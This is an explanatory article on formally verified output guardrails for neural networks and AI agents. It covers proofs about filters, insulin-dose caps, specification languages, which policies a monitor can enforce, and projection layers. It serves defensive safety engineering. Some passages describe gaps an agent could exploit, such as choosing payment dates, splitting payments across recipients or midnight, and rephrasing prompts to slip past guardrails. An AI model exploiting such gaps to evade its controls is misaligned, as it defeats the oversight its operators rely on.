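# Formally verified guardrails on neural network outputs, and their limits for high-dimensional outputs

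## What a verified guardrail proves

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. It turns an input into an output, such as sensor readings into a steering command, a question into a paragraph of text, or a patient's recent glucose levels into a dose of insulin. Its behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do with a new input. Engineers therefore often add a guardrail, which is any mechanism that inspects an output and allows, blocks or changes it before it takes effect.

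Guardrails on language models, the networks behind chatbots, include lists of banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, and second models that judge the first model's answers. Developers typically test such a classifier on a collection of attacks and count how many it catches, but this count does not show how well it would catch other attacks. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that these guardrails let forbidden outputs through, often after a user rephrases a prompt, and also block permitted outputs.

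People want proofs because a test finds only the failures that somebody thought to look for, while a proof also covers the inputs that nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, notes that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

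A verified guardrail is a checker or corrector that comes with a mathematical proof that everything it releases satisfies a written specification. The proof concerns the guardrail, which is usually a short conventional program. It does not concern the network. (Researchers can also certify some properties of a trained classifier itself, but that is a proof about a network, and a much harder one to get.)

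### The guarantee

Write f for the model, x for its input and y for the output it proposes, so that y = f(x). The specification S(x, y) is a mathematical statement that is true or false of each pair: true if y is an acceptable output on input x. The filter g is the part of the guardrail that makes the decision. It receives both x and y, and it releases y itself, a corrected version of y, or a fallback, which is a known safe output that it uses when it rejects the proposal. The guarantee is then:

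**for every x and every y, S(x, g(x, y)) holds.**

The guarantee covers every possible output y, without reference to the model f, so it holds even if f is badly trained, an attacker tampers with it, or the developer replaces it.

The direct alternative is to prove that S(x, f(x)) holds for every x. This proof has to follow the network's arithmetic across all its inputs, which may form a continuum, and it is impossible if the network violates S on even one of them. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers compressed a two-gigabyte lookup table into 45 small neural networks, each of which takes in five numbers about a nearby aircraft and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Researchers then wrote down ten safety properties and found that 36 of the 45 networks violated at least one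 that applied to them, so no verification tool can prove those 36 safe.

A filter can still make their outputs safe. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, attached a final layer that checks each set of scores against the specification and reorders them if they violate it. The method handles only the order of scores, so it covered nine of the ten properties and left out the tenth, which constrains an exact score. All 36 networks then met their specifications, and the layer added 0.26 milliseconds per decision. The added time depends on the specification and the number of output scores, not on the size of the network. Another method, which builds safety into training, also made all 36 networks safe, but the retrained networks agreed with the originals on only 94.4% of test points, compared with 100% for the corrected ones.

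The same idea appears in software for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling other programs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) represents the AI as a procedure with no body in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The checker must then assume that the procedure could return any action of the declared type. *FCP* (2026), a protocol for checking what language models generate, likewise treats the model as any function from the conversation so far to a proposal. Both proofs hold however capable the model is, as long as it can act only through the interface that the proof describes.

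All this requires a filter that can compute whether S holds. Checking "the dose is at most 5 units" takes one comparison, but nobody knows an exact test for "this answer is not deceptive", and Moon and Varshney put such properties outside the scope of their method.

### Checking, repairing and proving for all

Three different computational tasks hide in the phrase "making sure the output is safe", and their difficulty can differ enormously.

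Checking means deciding whether S(x, y) is true for one input x and one output y. One of the ACAS Xu properties requires that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest of the five scores. It takes three comparisons to decide whether the property applies (one for the distance and two for the speeds) and at most four more to decide whether the scores satisfy it.

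Repairing an output means finding another that satisfies S, preferably close to the one proposed. Suppose the property applies and the network's scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500. The first score, for "clear of conflict", is the lowest, so the output violates the property. The layer that Leino and colleagues built picks one way of complying, for instance that the first score must exceed the third. It treats each requirement as an arrow between two scores and checks for a loop, because a loop would require some score to be higher than itself. If there is no loop, it rearranges the five scores to respect the arrows, changing their order to 300, 900, 140, 100, 500. The second advisory still has the highest score, so the aircraft gets the same instruction.

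Checking the output took a few comparisons, but repairing it took a search. This search is quick in practice for ordering rules of this kind, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Sometimes no repair exists. If one rule requires the first score to be below the second whenever x is at most 0.5, and another requires the reverse whenever x is at least 0.5, then no output satisfies both rules when x is exactly 0.5. Leino and colleagues let their layer abstain in such cases and count abstention as compliance. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application. They note that an unmanned aircraft in flight cannot simply throw an error and stop computing.

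Proving for all means establishing a claim about every input, or about every pair of input and output, which checking individual cases cannot do when there are infinitely many. A verified guardrail needs one proof of this kind, about g, and g can be simple enough for the proof to be short. The simplest design uses only checking. It releases y if S(x, y) is true, and otherwise releases a fallback that depends only on x. If y passed the check, S holds because the check is correct. If the filter released the fallback, S holds because someone proved in advance that the fallback is acceptable for every x. This filter never has to repair an output, but building it requires the designer to name an acceptable fallback for every input.

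### Soundness and transparency

A filter is sound if it never releases an output that violates the specification. The guarantee above states this property, but a useless filter can also have it. For example, a filter that ignores the model and always releases the fallback is sound, and the proof takes one line. Amer and colleagues make the same point about a guard that blocks every output. Statistical guarantees share this weakness. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) derives a certificate that bounds how often a fallible judge misses a violation, and notes that a rule that blocks everything may satisfy it.

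A filter must also be transparent, meaning that it leaves outputs unchanged if they already meet the specification: whenever S(x, y) is true, g(x, y) = y. Researchers in runtime enforcement, the study of programs that watch other programs and intervene, have long required both soundness and transparency. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) explains that soundness alone does not limit how far the enforcer may interfere. Leino and colleagues use a different definition of transparency, in which their layer must keep the network's top-ranked choice whenever some acceptable ordering would keep it, but may change the scores beneath it. By definition, their layer may abstain only where no acceptable output exists.

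Transparency protects a well-behaved model from interference, but *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) points out that it places no condition on what happens to a system that violates the property being enforced. If every output a model proposes breaks the rules, a filter can be both sound and transparent while the user sees only the fallback.

### A cap on insulin doses

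People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin of their own, and many wear an insulin pump controlled by software that reads a glucose sensor. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial in which a neural network controlled the pump and kept patients in the target glucose range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established algorithm.

Suppose such a network proposes a dose every five minutes, and a doctor has decided that no single dose may exceed 5 units. The specification is 0 ≤ y ≤ 5. The filter releases 0 if y is negative, 5 if y is above 5, and y itself if it lies between. It also releases 0 if y is "not a number", a special value that results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any size comparison with this value is false, so a simpler rule ("if y is above 5, release 5, otherwise release y") would send it to the pump.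 Checking the four cases proves the filter sound, and the case where y is already within the limits proves it transparent. If the network proposes 40 units for any reason, the filter releases 5.

This proves fairly little about the patient's safety. Five units every five minutes comes to 60 units an hour, and every one of those doses satisfies the specification. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) explains that injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully and cannot be withdrawn, so doses that the filter approves one at a time accumulate in the body. The fallback can also cause harm. Too much insulin can kill within hours and too little can kill within days, so a filter that returned 0 for long enough would kill the patient.

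In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a dose filter on ten simulated patients. The filter moves each proposed dose to the nearest one within programmed limits on its size and on how fast it may change. They claim that this guarantees the limits and "not a safe glucose outcome". The worst-off fifth of the simulated patients spent 11.0% of the time with dangerously low glucose under normal conditions, and 37.4% when 5% of the sensor readings went missing at random. The limits constrain doses, so they can hold throughout such a run. In the run analysed for interventions, the filter altered every dose the planner proposed, so transparency, the property that a filter leaves doses already within the limits unchanged, never applied.

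A designer can instead write the specification in terms of glucose. Singh and Basu (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, derive conditions under which their controller keeps glucose inside a prescribed range, but they assume limits on how much meals disturb the patient and on the error in the controller's estimates. The theorem doesn't cover a meal large enough to exceed the assumed limit, whereas the cap on doses needed no assumption about meals. In most physical systems, a proof has to assume more about the world as its specification gets closer to the harm that people care about.

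GlucOS lets a learned model exceed a simple, trusted dosing rule by at most three hours' worth of background insulin. In a simulation, a malicious model tried to give 21 virtual patients ten times the right dose. Without the bound, the patients spent no time in the healthy range. With it, they spent 78.2% of their time there, compared with 88.4% under correct dosing. This is strong evidence that the bound is sensible, but the 78.2% is a simulation result and has not been proved.

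### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice. The point of the method is to keep the network out of the trusted base, which still includes a good deal else, even for a cap on a single number.

The proof concerns only the number 5, so the units must be right. If the pump uses different units, or someone has filled it with insulin of twice the expected strength, the patient gets a different dose from the one in the specification.

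A fixed cap on the insulin dose holds even if the glucose sensor is broken, but a rule such as "no insulin while glucose is below 70" may not, because the filter receives only the sensor's reading, not the patient's true glucose. Venugopalan and colleagues dealt with this by adding a variable for true glucose to their proof, though not to the running software, and relating it to the reading through the manufacturer's stated error limits. Their theorem about the patient therefore holds only if the sensor stays within those limits.

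The guarantee depends on an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which is that the AI can affect the outside world only through the verified filter. A second app with access to the pump would break this assumption, and so would faulty software between the filter and the pump. In an example from GlucOS, the user asks for 3 units, but the pump's driver, the program that translates commands for the hardware, sends the command twice. The patient receives 6 units, even though each command is under the 5-unit cap. The GlucOS team therefore placed a further check between the driver and the pump to compare what the driver sends with what the system ordered. They still assume that the pump hardware, the glucose monitor and the phone's operating system are free of attacks.

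The program that runs must match the program in the proof. The GlucOS team translated their code by hand, line by line, into a language with a proof checker, and used tests to compare the two versions. In the process they found nine bugs, none of them in the core dosing algorithms. The bugs were in places such as the user settings, which interacted with the dosing code in subtle ways. Other teams use software to narrow the gap between proof and program. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), a proof tool generated the code for the decision-making component from the proved definition. For the rest of the system, the evidence of a match is good but comes from tests, in which the system agreed with the specification on more than 70,000 random inputs.

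Finally, the proof checker is itself software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker, that made a bogus proof of the theorem show up as verified in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The code that runs a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified compression program on many generated inputs. The tests revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, supporting code that the program depends on but its proof did not cover.

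## Specification languages and the policies a filter can enforce

A cap on a single insulin dose can be written as one line of arithmetic. Other requirements concern the order of events, or the total dose a person has received since midnight. Several families of languages exist for writing these requirements in a form that a computer can evaluate. But a filter cannot enforce some one-line requirements, even if it can evaluate every part of them exactly.

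### Constraints on one input and one output

The simplest specifications relate one input to one output. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives the example of a small network that advises a pilot whether to land or go around. Its input is six numbers, including the aircraft's weight, its speed and the wind, and its output is two scores. The specification requires the first score to be higher than the second whenever all six numbers lie between −1 and 1.

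VNN-LIB is a text format that many verification tools share. In its original version, a file describes a counterexample, so the author writes the requirement back to front:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -1))
(assert (<= X_0 1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The X's are inputs and the Y's are outputs. The full file repeats the first two lines for each of the other five inputs. The tool searches within the limits for an input that makes the first score no higher than the second. If no such input exists, the network meets the specification.

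Vehicle is a higher-level language in which the author states the requirement directly:

```
forall x . inRange x => f x ! 0 > f x ! 1
```

Here f is the network, "! 0" picks out its first score, and inRange is a condition that the author defines separately. Software translates the line into queries for a verification tool. The author can also give the limits in ordinary units, such as knots, and separately define how to convert them into the scaled numbers the network receives. This makes unit errors easier to spot.

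Neither language has operators for time. A specification of this kind covers one decision, so a filter can check it without remembering anything.

### Sequences, time and margins

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of events. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Ray uses the example of an AI assistant that sends emails and makes payments for a user, and that must send nothing after the user revokes its access. In temporal logic this is:

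```
always (revoke → always not send)
```

The arrow means "if … then". To enforce the rule, a filter has to remember only whether a revocation has happened.

Signal temporal logic covers quantities that vary continuously, and its operators can carry time limits. For example, this formula requires glucose to stay at or above 70 for the next 60 minutes:

```
always[0,60] (glucose ≥ 70)
```

Besides a true-or-false verdict, this logic gives a numerical margin, called robustness. The margin of "glucose ≥ 70" at one moment is the reading minus 70. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. If the lowest reading in the hour is 82, the margin for "always" is 12, and if the lowest is 64, the margin is −6. The requirement holds if the margin is positive and fails if it is negative. The verdict remains correct as long as the measurement error is smaller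 than the size of the margin. If the margin is 12 and the sensor is never wrong by more than 10, the patient's true glucose also stayed above 70.

### Rules that carry data

Plain temporal logic can express only whether a "pay" event happens. Enforcing a limit of 100 per recipient per day also requires the recipient's name, the amount and a running total for each recipient, including those not listed in advance.

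A register automaton is a state machine with a fixed number of memory slots, called registers, which can store a value and later test whether another value equals it. It can express "only the person who logged in may open the file" by storing the name at login and comparing it with the name on each request. It cannot add up payments. Ray therefore adds a counter for each key, where a key may be a pair such as a recipient and a day. The payment rule becomes:

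```
on pay(recipient, amount, day):
  if spent[recipient, day] + amount > 100, reject
  otherwise add amount to spent[recipient, day]
```

Datalog is a language of rules that derive new facts from known ones. It suits permissions that pass from person to person:

```
may_read(P, D) :- owner(P, D).
may_read(P, D) :- may_read(Q, D), delegates(Q, P).
```

Two Datalog rules can state that a person may read a document if they own it, or if someone who may read it has delegated access to them. The second rule is recursive, so the rules cover chains of delegation of any length. Standard Datalog has no arithmetic, so policies that depend on daily totals need an extended version.

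Cedar, an authorisation language that Amazon developed, decides one request at a time:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"assistant",
        action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.spentToday + context.amount <= 100 };
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the surrounding program has to add up the day's payments to the recipient and supply the total as spentToday. That program therefore becomes part of the trusted base.

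### Safety and liveness

Whether a filter can enforce a rule depends less on the language than on when a violation becomes certain. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions in the 1980s, and Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, restate them for sequences of actions:

- A property is a **safety property** if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue.
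- A property is a **liveness property** if every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies it.

The daily cap is a safety property, because once a recipient has received 110 in a day, nothing later can undo the violation. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property, because however long a payment has gone unconfirmed, the confirmation could still arrive. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The only property that is both is the trivial one that every sequence satisfies.

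"Safety" in this technical sense is unrelated to harm. "Never send an email containing the word *apology*" is a safety property, while "The nurse eventually receives the alarm" is a liveness property, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

Some requirements are neither, because they do not concern single sequences. One example is that an assistant's emails must reveal nothing about a confidential file. Judging this requires knowing what the assistant would have written if the file had been different, but a filter can observe only what actually happened. (Urban's "hypersafety" belongs to this family of rules, which compare several runs of a program.) Schneider (2000) explains in *Enforceable Security Policies* that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file. This prevents that kind of leak but also blocks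 every harmless message.

### Stopping a program and editing its actions

Schneider showed that monitors that observe a program step by step and can only stop it enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor's decision depends only on the current run. It has no access to future steps, so it must stop the program if the run so far is unacceptable, even if a later step would have put things right. Every rejection also happens after finitely many steps. A rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property by definition.

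A monitor that works by stopping the program cannot enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than 10 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, since a violation is certain once someone has waited more than 10 seconds. But time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program, so the monitor cannot prevent the violation. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

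Schneider gives another example in which a customer pays for a service. After payment, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller may do nothing.

Ligatti and colleagues gave the monitor more power. Their edit automaton can suppress or insert actions, so it can hold actions back while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them all once they form an acceptable sequence. Suppose every session must eventually include an audit. A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce this, because it would have to let the first actions through before knowing whether an audit will follow. An edit automaton holds every action until the audit takes place and releases none if it never does.

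With this technique an edit automaton can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite sequence satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. The automaton can empty its store each time it reaches such a prefix. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, including the audit rule.

The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property. A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It closes every file, so the sequence is acceptable, but at least one file is always open after the first step. An edit automaton that waits until all the files are closed would never release this sequence, even though it should let it through unchanged.

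Holding back an action also requires that the program can carry on without the action's real effect. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, because nobody has received the email. The earlier paper *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) considers monitors that must release each acceptable action before they see the next one. It proves that if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. It can enforce more policies if something else restricts the program. For example, if another tool has already inserted a "close" command at every exit, the monitor can let the program open files, because every finished run will close them.

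### Blocking actions that cannot be undone

When an AI agent sends emails and moves money, its actions similarly take effect as soon as they are released. In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Ray worked out which policies a filter can enforce in this setting. The filter sees each proposed action before it takes effect, along with the history of released actions, and then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. The theorem assumes that the filter gets exact answers to every predicate in the policy. If a fallible judge supplies the answers, Ray derives only statistical guarantees. The theorem also treats a blocked action as having no effect, so it does not cover delays or repeated attempts.

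Ray's result, for any policy that at least one sequence satisfies, is:

**A filter can enforce the policy, soundly and transparently, if and only if the policy is a safety property and the filter can recognise which finite sequences are still acceptable.**

What a filter can recognise depends on what it may compute. Ray states the theorem for register automata with counters, and adds that if filters may run any program, some algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite sequence is still acceptable. Some safety properties fail this condition. For example, "Never email anyone a program that would run forever" is a safety property because the violation happens when the email is sent, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will run forever.

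One direction of the proof describes how to build the filter. The filter runs the machine that recognises acceptable sequences alongside the agent. If the agent's next action would take the machine into a rejecting state, the filter blocks the action and leaves the machine in its current state. The filter is sound because the released sequence never reaches a rejecting state, and transparent because an acceptable sequence never leads to one, so none of its actions are blocked.

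Conversely, no other policy is enforceable. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite sequence violates it even though every finite beginning of that sequence could still continue acceptably. When the filter receives this sequence one action at a time, the history and the proposed action at each step also begin some acceptable sequence. A transparent filter has to let that acceptable sequence through unchanged, so it must allow the action. It therefore releases the whole infinite sequence, which violates the policy. Ray then shows that the filter can recognise acceptable finite sequences by running it on a sequence and rejecting the sequence at the first action the filter refuses.

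Ray's argument about infinite sequences contains a slip. It defines a filter as sound if it never releases a finite beginning that cannot be extended to satisfy the policy. The infinite sequence in the proof contains no such beginning, so releasing it does not violate that definition. The argument works if soundness also requires every infinite released sequence to satisfy the policy, as it does in the 2005 paper by Ligatti and colleagues. The repaired theorem fits well with their earlier result about monitors that must release actions one by one, and extends it to actions that carry data. Ray also shows that neither substitution nor random choice by the filter enlarges the set of enforceable policies.

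### A daily cap and an unconfirmed payment

Suppose the assistant may pay each recipient at most 100 per day and proposes payments of 60, 30 and 20 to the same person on the same day.

| Proposed payment | Total if released | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | allow | 60 |
| 30 | 90 | allow | 90 |
| 20 | 110 | block | 90 |

The blocked payment leaves the total at 90, so a later payment of 10 would still go through. A payment of 20 to somebody else would also go through, because each recipient has a separate counter. The next day's payments use a new key, whose counter starts at 0, so the filter never has to reset a counter. A trusted clock has to attach the date to each payment, because if the agent could choose the date, it could give every payment a new one and never reach the cap.

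The filter could also stay within the cap by releasing a payment of 10 instead of 20, though this might be worse for the user than a refusal if the recipient needs the full amount.

Under the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", a transparent filter must allow the assistant's first proposed payment, because the sequence "pay, confirm" is acceptable. The money is then gone, and the filter can do nothing if no confirmation ever arrives. Blocking the payment would break transparency, because the filter would have interfered with a sequence that might have been acceptable.

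Ray notes that an edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding each payment until the confirmation comes, but this works only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the money having arrived. In Ray's version, one confirmation settles all earlier payments. If each payment needs its own confirmation and payments may overlap, the rule has the same form as the one about opening and closing files, and an edit automaton that must release acceptable sequences unchanged cannot enforce it either.

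A designer can replace the rule with one that a filter can enforce, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which is a safety property. The new rule does not guarantee that any confirmation arrives, but it limits the number of unconfirmed payments to one. It also blocks some payments that would have been confirmed later. Adding a deadline to the original rule ("confirmed within 24 hours") also makes it a safety property, but the filter cannot keep the deadline from passing, so this version has the same problem as the rule about the printer.

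Another option is to check the whole plan before any of it runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) treats a plan as a finite list of actions and defines it as safe if the list satisfies a temporal-logic formula. This definition allows any such formula, so it uses "safety property" more loosely than Alpern and Schneider do. In a finite plan, "eventually" means "before the plan ends", so a checker can reject a plan in which a payment has no later confirmation step. The checker cannot establish that the confirmation step will succeed when it runs.

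### Whether a policy forbids anything

Ray's decidability results concern whether a written policy forbids anything at all, meaning whether any finite sequence of actions leads to its rejecting state. If none does, the policy is useless, and its author has probably made a mistake. This question is separate from whether a particular payment breaks the policy, which the filter can work out at each step, and from whether the agent will ever attempt a forbidden payment.

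Ray proves that no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it forbids anything, if policies may use two counters that they can increment, decrement and test for zero. A machine with two such counters can be programmed to carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. Ray writes the machine's program as a policy in which each "tick" action carries out one instruction and the rejecting state is the halt instruction. The policy then forbids something if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that could decide the question for every policy could also decide whether every program halts. A filter can still enforce such a policy easily, by carrying out one instruction per tick and blocking the tick that would reach the halt instruction.

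For a more limited language, Ray proves that the question is in PSPACE, so an algorithm can answer it using memory that grows polynomially with the policy's length, although it may need exponential time. In this language, counters never go down. A rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter, and each key's counters change only through actions that name that key. Registers may test values for equality, and separate parts of a policy may not refer to each other.

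Two simplifications make the search finite. First, with a cap of 100, all totals above 100 have the same consequences because the counter never decreases. The algorithm can therefore treat them as a single value, which leaves only 102 cases: 0 to 100, and "over". Second, recipients do not affect each other's counters, so one of many recipients can exceed the cap if and only if a lone recipient can. The algorithm therefore has to examine only one recipient, even if the filter will handle millions.

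The limits on the language are partly necessary. If a policy could compare two rising counters, their difference would behave like a counter that goes up and down, and the question could become undecidable again. The limited language still covers many common rules, including per-recipient caps, daily quotas, "log in before access" and "send nothing after revocation", but not a cap that subtracts refunds from the total.

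The proofs are written out in full, but no proof assistant has checked them. Ray supplies a program as a regression check. It compares the simplified counters with real ones for caps up to 3 and checks the other steps on sequences of up to five actions.

### Contradictory, vacuous and incomplete rules

A filter enforces the specification as written, so proving the filter correct does not protect against mistakes in the specification. Software can find some of these mistakes.

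Rules are contradictory if nothing satisfies all of them, like the two rules on network scores that leave no acceptable output when the input is exactly 0.5. For constraints made of linear comparisons, a solver can search for such an input. For temporal logic, algorithms can decide whether any sequence satisfies a formula, but a policy may pass this test and still be useless. A sequence without payments satisfies both "every payment is eventually confirmed" and "never confirm anything", so the test finds no contradiction, even though the two rules together prevent the assistant from ever making a payment. In a filter that blocks, the only symptom may be that every payment fails. Ray's check would miss this problem because it looks for something that the policy forbids, and this policy forbids every payment.

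A rule is vacuous if it holds only because its condition never applies. Suppose someone writing a VNN-LIB file swaps the limits on an input, requiring it to be at least 1 and at most −1. No input satisfies this, so the tool finds no counterexample and reports that the network meets the specification. Deleting the output constraints and searching again reveals the error, because any allowed input would now count as a counterexample, yet the tool still finds none. Verification tools for temporal logic can run a similar check by replacing part of a formula and testing whether the result changes. Cedar's validator catches misspelt names by comparing each policy with a declared list of actions and attributes. Separate tools use a solver to find policies that can never apply.

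Ray's check detects vacuous policies in the limited language, but it takes the list of possible actions as given. If the policy refers to "revoke" and the real system records the event as "access_revoked", the check correctly reports that some sequence violates the policy, but the rule will never take effect.

Incomplete rules are the hardest to find, because the missing requirement isn't written down. Schneider gives the example of the ban on sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message. Some of those ways may be deep in the system. The payment cap also has gaps, since the assistant can pay 100 to each of eleven people in one day, or pay one person 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after. Neither gap makes the rule contradictory or vacuous, so consistency and vacuity checks won't report a problem.

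To find such gaps, someone has to ask further questions, such as "can the assistant spend more than 1,000 in a day?". This is still necessary when a language model writes the formal rule from a prose description, since Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which most such translations had the wrong meaning. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from the formal rule, running it on invented scenarios, and building a prototype. If the rule is written as a state machine, a designer can run a scenario by giving the machine a list of actions, and so can test the midnight payments before the assistant is put to use.

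## Projecting numerical outputs onto a safe set

Blocking works for a payment, but it works poorly when a network sets the output of every generator in a power grid, because the grid needs instructions at every moment. If a few of the numbers are slightly too high, the filter can instead release the nearest set of numbers that satisfies the specification, which is called projection. The cap on insulin doses was a projection of a single number, since 5 is the permitted dose closest to 40.

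### One linear limit

Suppose a network proposes 70 and 50 megawatts for two generators that share a line with a capacity of 100 megawatts. The proposal is the vector y = (70, 50), and the limit has the form a·y ≤ b, where a·y is the result of multiplying matching components and adding the products. Here a = (1, 1) and b = 100, so the proposal breaks the limit because 70 + 50 = 120.

The shortest way to reduce a·y is to move directly against a, so the corrected vector is z = y − ta for some number t. Then a·z = a·y − t‖a‖², where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of a's components. Setting a·z equal to b gives t = (a·y − b)/‖a‖². If y already satisfies the limit, t should be 0, so the full formula is:

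**z = y − ta, where t = max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²**

For the generators, the excess is 20 and ‖a‖² is 2, so t is 10 and the filter releases (60, 40). No permitted pair is closer to the proposed (70, 50), because a move of length d can lower a·y by at most d‖a‖. Removing an excess of 20 therefore takes a move of at least 20/√2 ≈ 14.1, which is the distance from (70, 50) to (60, 40). The filter is sound because the released total never exceeds 100, and transparent because t is 0 for every proposal within the limit.

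Choosing the nearest safe output gives a one-megawatt change the same importance in either generator. If changes to the first generator cost more, the designer can give them more weight. Counting the first generator's squared change three times gives 65 and 35, which also total 100. *Convex-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and Hou, 2026) trains a network to choose such weights. The weights affect which safe output the filter picks but not which outputs are safe.

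### Several limits at once

Suppose the second generator must also produce at least 45. Correcting only the total gives (60, 40), which breaks the new rule, and then raising 40 to 45 brings the total to 105. The nearest pair that satisfies both rules is (55, 45). With several limits, the nearest point generally has no single formula, so software must solve a quadratic program, which here means minimising the squared distance subject to linear constraints. Control engineers solve the same problem with limits that depend on a machine's current state.

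*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) avoids the search by not requiring the nearest point. Its formula moves each quantity that breaks a limit exactly to that limit and leaves every other limited quantity unchanged. In the example, the total falls from 120 to 100 and the second generator stays at 50, so the first must drop by the full 20. The result, (50, 50), satisfies both rules but lies 20 from the proposal, compared with 15.8 for (55, 45).

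This formula works only if the constraint matrix has full row rank, meaning that none of the limited quantities can be calculated from the others. There can therefore be no more limited quantities than outputs, although each quantity may have both a lower and an upper limit. This restriction is serious because it excludes even a simple system of two generators with their own capacities and a shared line. That system has three limited quantities, and the total on the line is the sum of the other two. Min and Azizan suggest using an optimisation solver when the formula does not apply.

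Another family of methods starts from a point known to be safe, draws a line from it to the proposal, and stops at the edge of the safe set. The line from (34, 46) to (70, 50) reaches the limit at (52, 48). RAYEN, an earlier method, works this way but needs a new starting point whenever a new input changes the limits. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) also guarantees safe outputs without an iterative solver. It cautions that researchers know less about how far constraint layers leave the answer from the best permitted one, especially when the layers change the network's output a lot.

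### Training a network through the projection

Developers can add a projection after training, or make it the network's last layer and train the network with the layer in place. In the second case, training has to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error after the projection. This is simple when the proposal violates only one limit, because small changes to the proposal along the vector *a* don't affect the released output, and changes at right angles to it carry through in full. As with any verified filter, the guarantee does not depend on the training.

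*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) showed how to differentiate the solution of a general quadratic program by differentiating the equations that the optimal solution satisfies. The solver has already done the slowest part of that calculation when it finds the solution, so the derivatives take almost no extra computation. Solving time grows with the cube of the problem's size, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit below 1,000 dimensions. In some of their experiments, the OptNet layer learned its constraints from data. A guardrail needs constraints fixed by the designer, because satisfying a learned constraint doesn't prove that the output meets the written specification.

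Training through the layer can greatly improve the answers. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a problem with 100 variables and 100 quadratic limits, measuring how much worse the network's answer scored than the best permitted answer. This gap averaged 0.012% when the layer was in place during training, and 3.942% when it was added to a network already trained with penalties for violations. Two other repair methods applied to the same trained network also left gaps of about 4%, so most of the gap probably came from the network's proposals. This comparison rests on a single training run.

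### Whether the limits make the network less capable

A network that always outputs 0 satisfies "the output must be below 1", but it is useless. Min and Azizan prove that if a family of networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, the same networks with their layer attached can still approximate every one of those functions that obeys the limits.

The theorem assumes that every input has at least one acceptable output and that the limited quantities are independent. It also assumes that the inputs come from a closed and bounded region and that the coefficients in the limits vary continuously with the input.

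The proof compares the network with the function it should approximate. That function obeys the limits, so a network output close to the function's output can break a limit only slightly and needs only a small correction. The assumptions about independence, bounded inputs and continuity bound the ratio of the correction to the violation. Without them, two limits could become almost identical for some inputs, and a small violation might then require a very large correction.

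The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it or that it will be small. The experiments are encouraging but small. On a problem with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, HardNet reached an average objective of −14.10, where lower is better, compared with −14.28 for a conventional optimiser. It violated no constraints and processed the test set in 6.69 milliseconds, while the optimiser took 1,182 milliseconds.

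### Larger convex problems

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Linear limits always produce convex sets, and so do some curved limits, such as a maximum length for a vector.

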